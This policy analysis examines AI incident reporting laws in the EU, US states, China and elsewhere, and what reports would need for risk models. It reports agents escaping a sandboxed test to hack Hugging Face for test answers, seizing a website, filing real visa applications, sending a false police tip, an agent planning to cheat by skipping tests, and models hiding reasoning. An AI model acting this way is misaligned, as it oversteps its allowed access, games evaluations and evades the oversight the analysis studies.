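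Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could improve incident data more than another reporting deadline would. If a company reports no incidents, a regulator cannot easily tell whether any occurred. An auditor with access to the company's internal records might be able to, provided that the audit covers how the company detects and classifies incidents.

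### Duties outside the EU and the United States

Mengesha and colleagues state that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. But China and Vietnam did, although China's rules define the reportable event very differently.

Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to tell the authorities when they discover illegal content or someone using their service for illegal activities. For illegal content, the provider must also stop generating or transmitting it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. For illegal activities, it must also act against the user and keep records. These duties are specific to AI, but they don't depend on harm. A banned political statement could trigger a report, while harmful but lawful medical advice might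 not. A count of these reports would therefore partly measure what China prohibits and how closely companies monitor their users.

China also has general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which have applied since November 2025. Most network operators must report a relatively major incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. These rules could apply to an AI company that suffers a serious breach, as they could to any other company that runs a network.

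Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, in force since March 2026, is closer to the European model. It requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents, which it defines to include events that risk causing significant harm. As written, it therefore covers some near misses that Article 73 omits.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes close to requiring companies to report incidents. Article 32 requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The ministry could learn about incidents this way, but the Act does not define which events a company would have to report or set a deadline for reporting each one.

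A broader survey suggests that working arrangements for reporting AI incidents are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses. The survey measured how well prepared countries are, so it doesn't show which ones legally require reporting.

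### Could an outsider calculate an incident rate?

For each law examined above in enough detail to judge, the answer is no, because none requires companies to report exposure.

| Law | Near misses | Exposure figures | Records an outsider could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | Not required | None guaranteed |
| EU, Article 55 with the Code | Only in connection with a serious incident | Not required | None guaranteed |
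| California | Some cases of deception | Not required | Yearly anonymised totals |
| New York | Some cases of deception | Not required | No individual reports |
| China | Illegal content or use, even without harm | Not required | None guaranteed |

California gives outsiders the most information, but even its summary has limits. If eight developers were subject to the law and the first annual report listed two incidents, an analyst could calculate a rate of 0.25 incidents per developer per year. But one developer might serve a billion people and another a few thousand businesses, and the anonymised totals would not reveal which of them had the incidents. If New York also published a total of two, there could have been two, three or four separate incidents, and nobody outside the two governments could tell which incidents were in both totals.

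A summary with no incidents would be even less informative. If the eight developers' risks were independent and they reported everything, a year without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual risk per developer was below about 31%. The definition also excludes almost all the harms that happen often enough to yield useful counts, such as bad advice, mistaken payments and leaked customer files.

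Regulators could get better usage figures than outsiders can. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order companies to explain their systems, so it could ask for usage figures during an investigation. But the AI Act allows the office to use information collected under these powers only for the Act's own purposes, which probably prevents it from simply handing the figures to insurers.

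The AI Act may eventually lead companies to record some of the missing figures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Code of Practice has a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse the data. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plans of high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules takes effect. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to track how often people use each system, although Article 73 would still not require them to include that figure in incident reports.

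## Did those laws capture the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. Most of the known cases happened during testing, and none is known to have injured anyone, so they were hard to capture under laws written mainly around severe harm. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no such incident had clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws by the end of November. In Europe, OpenAI formally reported one incident but not two others.

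Compulsory reports revealed none of the incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, finds that the public learned of them only from independent researchers, AI companies, the organisations the agents breached, and government evaluators.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped, got online and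 broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

Because the victim went public first, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI would have disclosed a breach that no outsider had noticed. But OpenAI later released far more than it had to. It published a technical report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation around the same time. The San Francisco news site Mission Local points out that the outside investigators could do this only because OpenAI chose to give them access.

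In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A risk modeller would ask much the same questions, because the answers show which safeguards failed and how likely they are to fail again. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, has since partly answered the last question. It reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during testing in May, before the breach, but let the training continue.

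### Why California required no report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena's analysis shows how officials could reach that view. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if three conditions all hold.

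One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques. The agents tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may have just been using every available means to complete the task. Early accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide this.

The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reads SB 53 as excluding evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law.

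Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach caused limited financial harm and nothing close to the mass casualties the law is meant to address.

A developer could think each of the three conditions probably holds and still reasonably doubt that all of them do. If the conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be about 22% (0.6³). Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether it increased the risk to the public, without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt.

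Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and SB 53 did not cover those either. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach and perhaps some near misses, but not an agent that misused a public website.

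California has since used other powers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported on 18 September that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new safety rules, which revive parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November that Bonta had then sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records that an SB 53 report would not contain, and some might become public in court.

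### Whether Europe required one

OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty comes mainly from the Act's definition of harm and its treatment of unreleased models.

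Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. They cite the Lawfare article in support, although that article's summary describes the breach as reportable. They add that the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but isn't binding. The voluntary Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, so companies that signed it have a stronger reason to report than others.

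Unreleased models are a bigger problem for the incident record. According to Huxiu, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company puts the model on the market. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that other lawyers also believe the exemption covers testing.

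The Hugging Face breach involved both the unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had apparently already been released. If it had involved only the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the breach to the AI Office, even if the damage had been identical. Companies usually test their most capable models before release, and sometimes remove safeguards to do so. A record that left out these tests would miss some of the incidents most relevant to future risk.

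OpenAI appears to have interpreted its duty narrowly. In May, its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a makeshift message board. They also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the first incident, and a week later independent researchers revealed the second. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had sent the AI Office no formal report on either. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv describes the missing RubyGems report as a breach of the EU's rules but concedes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. If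 OpenAI's account is correct, the RubyGems episode may not have been a serious incident.

OpenAI therefore formally reported one of these three incidents, the one whose victim had gone public. Three cases are too few to estimate a reporting rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 1% to 91%. They are also not a random sample, because they are the ones that a victim, journalists or researchers happened to find.

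The AI Office has learned more by requesting information from companies. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August and had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies by the end of that month, according to Huxiu. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerned a model that had entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. Constantin notes that each company had earlier supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them inadequate.

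*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. A complete set of incident reports would already have contained this information. The Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, which an initial incident report might not cover.

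### Visa applications and a false police tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different kind of incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems.

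Anthropic does not appear to have had a legal duty to report the applications, which caused no injury or theft and posed no obvious catastrophic risk. It told the government anyway. This is better evidence for voluntary disclosure than the Hugging Face case, because no outsider is known to have traced the applications to Anthropic first.

Risk modellers can learn from the disclosure that a broken test environment can lead an agent to act in the real one. The count of 20 real applications is less useful without the number of times the practice form failed. If the form failed 40 times, the model filed a real application in half of those cases, but if it failed 20,000 times, the rate was one in 1,000. It is also unclear whether to count the applications as 20 incidents or as one recurring fault.

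Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Better monitoring would have shortened it, but a legal deadline might not have, because California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. A company could meet it even if it took months to notice what its model had done.

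A deadline would have mattered more in Australia. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. A 15-day limit would have halved the wait. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

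### The White House's demand

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" and has named its new AI task force the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, Hoefer reports, the task force demanded that developers immediately disclose any incident their models cause and promptly repair the damage. It held its first formal meeting within days and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to set up a channel for companies to alert the federal government to such incidents.

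A day later, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents. The task force's demand also seems to have no statute behind it, since Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, but it is also voluntary.

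The federal practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble such an incident, and the Hugging Face breach fits the definition even more clearly. The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

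An event does not count as a control incident if its main cause is an attacker's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page. Counting these events separately would help a risk modeller, because the number of hijacked agents depends partly on the number of attackers, while the number that misbehave unprompted depends more on training and the task. A combined count would hide a change in either. Companies that follow the practices would also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and identify the root cause. The practices would cover most of the incidents of 2026 but do not oblige anyone to report them.

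### What a risk modeller could learn

| Incident | Was a report compulsory? | Who received one | What the public record offers a modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Not in California, officials said; disputed in the EU | AI Office | Circumstances, an earlier warning and outside findings |
| Anthropic model enters three organisations' systems | Not in California; disputed in the EU | AI Office received documents, but no formal report is known | Number of organisations and of transcripts searched |
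| OpenAI agents take over a German-language website | Not in California; unclear in the EU | No formal report to the AI Office | That it happened, and how the agents used the site |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Unclear in the EU | No formal report to the AI Office | Conflicting accounts of what the agents tried to do |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | No clear duty | US government | Number filed and the trigger, but not how often the trigger occurred |
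| Anthropic model sends a false police tip | No clear duty | Philadelphia police | Time taken to detect the error |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | No clear duty in the US | Australian government | Time between discovery and notice |
| Gemini hacks three companies | No clear duty in the US | No official report is known | Number of companies and delay before the public learned |

Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts comes closest to supplying a rate. If the three intrusions came from three of those transcripts, the rate was 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later disclosed another incident that the search had missed, and including that one case would raise the rate by a third, to about 1 in 35,000.

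By contrast, the British government's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high. Its agents were all attempting one hacking challenge, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents behave when doing office work. No compulsory report has given the public a comparable rate.

### Did the laws fail?

The state laws missed these incidents partly because legislators wrote them to cover catastrophes, though they could have chosen a lower threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they use the same definition and would probably have missed the same events.

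SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and California's officials lost more from that gap than risk modellers outside government did. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the state only a brief report, which outsiders could not have requested. Modellers got much more from OpenAI's own technical report and the outside investigation. But with a compulsory report, officials would have heard about the breach directly from OpenAI and had a basis for further questions.

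The European law did somewhat better. The AI Office received a formal notice of the most serious known OpenAI incident and could demand information that the companies had not volunteered. The law's reporting duty had applied for almost a year by then, although the office could not enforce it until August. The main weakness was that companies could decide which incidents were serious. The AI Office learned of some of the other incidents from the press and independent researchers.

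Voluntary disclosure produced most of the useful detail, and the visa applications show that it can reveal incidents outsiders might never have found. But it was also selective and often late. Nobody in government can answer KQED's question about how often unreleased models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

Companies may also become less candid. Hoefer warns that a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Fischer and Presta believe that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack others, because the federal anti-hacking law requires proof of intent. But California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once the victim had disclosed the breach, but a company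 that finds an incident nobody else has noticed may now be more reluctant to disclose it.

Researchers could estimate what share of incidents companies disclose by comparing the incidents outsiders find with those the companies had already disclosed. If outsiders found 50 incidents and companies had already disclosed 20 of them, the disclosure rate would be about 40%, provided that disclosed incidents were no easier to find than hidden ones. There are too few cases from 2026 for this calculation, and outsiders are more likely to find incidents that leave traces on public websites. A regulator could make the same comparison using the reports it receives. If companies had a clear legal duty to report, each missing incident would also give the regulator grounds to investigate the company.

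## What would reports have to contain to be useful for risk models?

New York will ask companies that report a critical safety incident for the same four basic items as California, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A modeller could count these reports but often couldn't tell from them what an incident cost or which safeguard failed.

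Risk models need data on how often incidents happen, how much harm they do, what causes them, which system was responsible and how much people used it. Three proposed forms would supply much of this, but none would supply usable figures on how much people used the system.

### Three proposed forms

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, list the components that CSET wants in compulsory reports. They drew on 12 databases and documents about AI harm and on seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their list is strongest on severity, covering how acute the harm was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it fell mainly on one group, and whether it could be remedied. They leave the design of a severity scale to later work, so two officials could still grade the same incident differently.

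*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which has 29 criteria chosen from 88 in four existing sources. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the size of the loss are optional. That suits a form open to anyone, including a victim who doesn't know which model a company uses. But a valid report might not show which year the incident happened, which a modeller would need to know. National authorities can make more fields compulsory, and would have to do so to get data for risk models.

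Sidhu and colleagues' template handles uncertainty best. Reporters mark each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, so a modeller can distinguish an unknown loss from a loss of zero. The template also separates the date an incident began from the date someone detected it, so a modeller can work out how long faults go unnoticed. A shared identifier links the first report of an incident to later ones, which prevents double counting.

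| What a modeller needs | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Start and end dates; incident or near miss | Date of first occurrence (optional) | Start, detection and end dates |
| Severity | Acuteness, duration, number harmed, remedy | Grade (compulsory); losses, deaths and injuries (optional) | Users and non-users affected; economic damage |
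| Cause | Technical and other factors; existing safeguards | Links to training data, model or misuse (optional) | Suspected factors; known safeguards; autonomy and tools |
| Attribution | Developer, operator and deployer; technical documents | AI's role (compulsory); system and company (optional) | Model name and version; main or contributing system |
| Exposure | None | Breadth of deployment, in four grades (optional) | None |

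Two of the names in the CSET list are misleading. Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as the number of people harmed, not the number exposed, and "frequency" as how often those people experience the harm. If a chatbot gives 40 people bad medical advice twice a week, the values are 40 and twice a week, whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a hundred million.

The OECD's "breadth of deployment" comes closer, but its grades range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. A bank's chatbot that holds 10 million conversations a year could therefore count as a narrow deployment, while a specialist tool with 5,000 users in 30 countries would count as widespread.

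### Why exposure needs a separate report

Adding a usage field to the incident form would not give modellers an accurate incident rate, because companies fill in the form only after an incident. Suppose ten companies each hold 10 million conversations a year, and two have one incident each. If those two report their usage, the modeller sees two incidents in 20 million conversations, or 0.1 per million. The true rate is two in 100 million, or 0.02 per million. The estimate is five times too high because it leaves out the eight companies that had no incidents and so filed no form.

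Every company required to report incidents therefore has to report its exposure at regular intervals too, even if it has had no incidents. California's separate mileage reports for self-driving cars already work this way.

AI has no single unit of exposure equivalent to miles driven for cars. The natural unit is a conversation for a chatbot, a run for a safety test, and perhaps a payment ordered or a file changed for an agent. A useful exposure report would state the unit, the period, the version of the system and the kind of use, so that analysts could match it to the incidents.

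### An invented report, and the rates it yields

A hypothetical company that sells a customer-service agent to shops files the following report, based on the template from Sidhu and colleagues with an added line for near misses.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Follow-up | |
| Start date | 2 March | Estimated |
| Detection date | 16 March | Known |
| End date | 17 March | Known |
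| System | Refund agent, version 4.2 | |
| Autonomy and tools | Pays refunds without human approval | |
| What the system did | Ordered refunds far above the purchase price | |
| Economic damage | $24,000, from 12 overpayments | Known |
| Near misses | 36 more overpayments, which banks blocked | Known |
| Suspected causes | Agent misread prices; payment tool had no upper limit | |

A modeller can calculate an average loss of $2,000 and a detection delay of about two weeks from this, but still not a rate. Suppose the company also files an exposure report for January to March, stating that its agents held 1.2 million conversations, 200,000 of them with version 4.2, which ordered 10,000 refunds.

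| Events | Exposure | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 overpayments | 1.2 million conversations, all versions | 10 |
| 12 overpayments | 200,000 conversations, version 4.2 | 60 |
| 12 overpayments | 10,000 refunds, version 4.2 | 1,200 |
| 48 attempted overpayments | 10,000 refunds, version 4.2 | 4,800 |

An insurer pricing a year's cover would start with the first rate, because its client will use good and bad versions over the year. An engineer comparing versions would want the second or third. The last row is the most useful for a scenario model because it separates the agent's mistakes from the safeguard that caught most of them. Banks blocked 36 of the 48, so a quarter got through:

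4,800 × 0.25 = 1,200 overpayments per million refunds

If the overpayments were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the first rate would run from about 5 to 17 per million conversations. But all 12 came from the same fault, so the uncertainty about next year is wider. The data show how much damage this fault did, but a modeller would need reports on many faults to estimate how often a new version has one.

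### Which near misses companies should report

The near misses in the invented report quadrupled the number of events available for analysis. Dixon and Frase would make it compulsory to report near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. They would keep the reporting of hazards voluntary, partly because a large number of reports about mere risks could overwhelm the system.

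Near misses could do the same. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a company with ten harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses. If each report took two hours, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, the company would spend 6,000 hours on them, about the annual work of three employees.

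For AI the ratio could be much higher. A popular chatbot's filters may block thousands of dangerous requests a day, and somebody could argue that each one nearly caused harm. "Could have caused harm" is therefore too loose for a legal threshold. Wei and Heim list alternatives, including naming specific types of event or setting thresholds by outcome, system behaviour or breach of a procedure, but they don't decide which would suit AI.

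Poorly worded rules can let companies dispute what they must report. When NHTSA was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled cars for a fault it had said was not a safety problem. Precise wording can also leave gaps. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not disclose thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. Aniket Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

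A workable compromise would be to require individual reports only for near misses in which a single safeguard, or luck, prevented severe harm. The US nuclear regulator similarly screens events by how close they came to core damage. Companies would report other near misses as quarterly totals for each type. The 36 blocked refunds would be one line in a table, while an agent's escape from a test environment would need its own report. Modellers would lose little, because for common mistakes they mainly need counts. However, companies would decide how many safeguards had been left, so an optimistic company would file fewer individual reports.

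### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's policy brief, published in September 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, would widen the duty to report. One would add near misses, and the other would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would close the gap that left lawyers arguing about whether Europe's rules apply to unreleased models. It would also give modellers earlier data, because companies often test dangerous abilities before customers can use them.

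Testing is a different kind of exposure from ordinary use. Testers may remove safeguards or set tasks that invite misbehaviour, so pooling test runs with customers' conversations would give an incident rate that is accurate for neither. Reports on internal incidents would need to state which safeguards were on and how many test runs the company had carried out.

GovAI also proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't require. Dixon and Frase make a similar proposal, and point out that investigators could improve estimates of the number of people affected and find earlier cases that nobody had noticed. But investigators will choose the worst incidents, whose causes may differ from those of ordinary ones. Also investigating a small random sample of minor incidents would give modellers a more representative set of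 causes.

The fourth recommendation is to make the attribution of agents more reliable. After the Hugging Face breach, the public had to wait for OpenAI to identify its own agents. Without a dependable way to trace an agent to its operator, victims and companies may report the same event without anyone being able to match their reports. The fifth recommendation is to specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

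In its last two recommendations, GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and that developers be required to plan how to fix failures. Regulators would check that developers had done so, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. A record of fixes also shows modellers when an old failure rate no longer applies.

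These seven recommendations would give modellers more events and better explanations of them. None would require anyone to report usage, so outsiders still could not calculate an incident rate even if governments adopted them all.

### Explaining what an agent did

In the invented report, the overpayments resulted from an agent misreading prices, but several other faults could cause them too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular use, and include an unclear task, excessive access to a tool or a malicious instruction on a web page. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

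The refund case has several possible explanations, and each implies a different pattern of future incidents. The connecting software might have dropped a decimal point before the price reached the model, and that fault would affect every shop until the company fixed it. A customer might have hidden an instruction in a message, a trick that would become more common as fraudsters learned it. Or the agent might have received the right price and made a mistake with it, an error that might recur at a steady rate.

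To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of information. Activity logs show what the agent received and did. System documentation describes the model and the software around it, and investigators may also need access to the system itself. Information about the agent's tools shows what they could do and whether they worked. The paper separates what companies should put in a report from what they should keep and show to investigators on request. Requiring all of it in the report would be unmanageable, but companies need to keep their logs so that investigators can examine them.

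Many agents also produce a chain of thought, a written record of intermediate reasoning. In one OpenAI evaluation, this record showed an agent planning to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But the paper warns that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning gives models incentives to mislead the people who test and investigate them. If so, a log of payments and commands is better evidence than the agent's own account.

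Conversation logs alone will not explain every failure. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial individually. An investigator would have needed a record of those changes, which conversation logs would not contain.

### Open models have no single operator

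When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers and the developer may never hear about an incident, whereas everything so far assumes that a company can see what its model does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to span the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that use the model. They also argue that laws based on the computing power used in training overlook the risks of agents, and would rather judge risk by a system's autonomy, tool use and setting.

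Their proposal would work best for legitimate businesses. A shop that runs an open model still knows about its mistaken refunds, and a cloud company can count how often customers call the open models it hosts. But Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it. Victims and security firms could, but they might not know which model it used.

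Exposure is also harder to measure. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with ten million customers, and users share copies with one another. A reporting duty probably cannot produce a reliable incident rate for open models in private use. Modellers would have to rely on surveys and estimates from cloud companies.

### Why learning and punishment pull in different directions

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm before it is reported, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. Their review of nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, shows how the goal affects the other choices.

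| Choice | If the aim is to learn | If the aim is to hold companies to account |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Near misses as well as harm | Mostly severe harm |
| Duty | Often voluntary | Usually compulsory |
| Recipient | Often a body that cannot punish | Usually a regulator |
| Reporter's identity | Often confidential or anonymous | Usually known, so officials can follow up |
| Afterwards | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and fines |

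The conflict arises because the same sentence can be both data for a risk model and evidence against the company. If an engineer writes, "We saw this behaviour in May and continued the test," a modeller can use the sentence to estimate how often warnings precede an accident, and a lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about the danger.

Removing the threat of punishment does not guarantee participation. US regulators copied aviation's confidential reporting system for the railways, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim fear that AI developers would be similarly reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details. But Denmark's aviation rules showed that lawmakers can make reporting compulsory without punishing those who report.

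### Safe harbours, confidentiality and staged reports

Safe harbours address the fear of liability. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they say they would, and a company's lawyers may be more cautious than a doctor. The pilot that GovAI suggests would show whether AI companies respond in the same way.

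Lawmakers can limit the harm a safe harbour does to victims by protecting the report but not the facts behind it. A customer who lost money could still demand the agent's logs, but could not use the company's own analysis as an admission of fault. This would work only if the logs existed, and Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would hurt both victims and investigators. The safe harbour therefore also needs GovAI's rule on preserving data.

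IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining liability protection with a financial incentive. In the voluntary version of its scheme, developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. If the deposit were $10 million and $2 million were returned each year, a developer would have a reason to keep cooperating for five years. But someone would have to judge good faith, and a developer that concealed its incidents could look the same as one that had none.

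Confidentiality is easier to offer, and for risk modelling it is better than full anonymity, because officials who know who sent a report can ask for missing details. But it also means that outside researchers see less. An authority could reduce that loss by publishing standardised records without names after a delay, though readers could still identify some companies from the circumstances.

Staged reports are useful because companies must report incidents before they have had time to understand them. Wei and Heim, like Sidhu and colleagues, favour a short first report that the company later corrects and completes. This lets officials respond within days without making engineers guess at the cause. But unfinished reports can mislead modellers. If companies complete their reports on small losses and leave disputed large losses marked "unknown", the average loss calculated from finished reports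 will be too low. An authority should therefore publish how many reports remain incomplete and follow up on the most serious ones first.

### What reporting costs, and whether it is worth it

Filling in a form takes little time, but investigating an incident and preserving the evidence can take far longer. Overlapping duties add to the work. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, according to Wei and Heim. IAPS has proposed a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. This would spare companies some repetition.

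Lawmakers could also require less information. The OECD's form has a field for which of its AI principles an incident concerns, and CSET's has one for an ethical impact assessment. These may help policymakers, but neither would change a loss estimate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that confusing incident reporting with information sharing and emergency response produces systems too broad to act on. Its members would bear much of the cost of a broad duty, but the argument is sound. A form should include a field only if someone will use the answer. A small shop that buys its agent from another company still could not supply most of the technical details, so a fair law would require the shop to report only what it can see.

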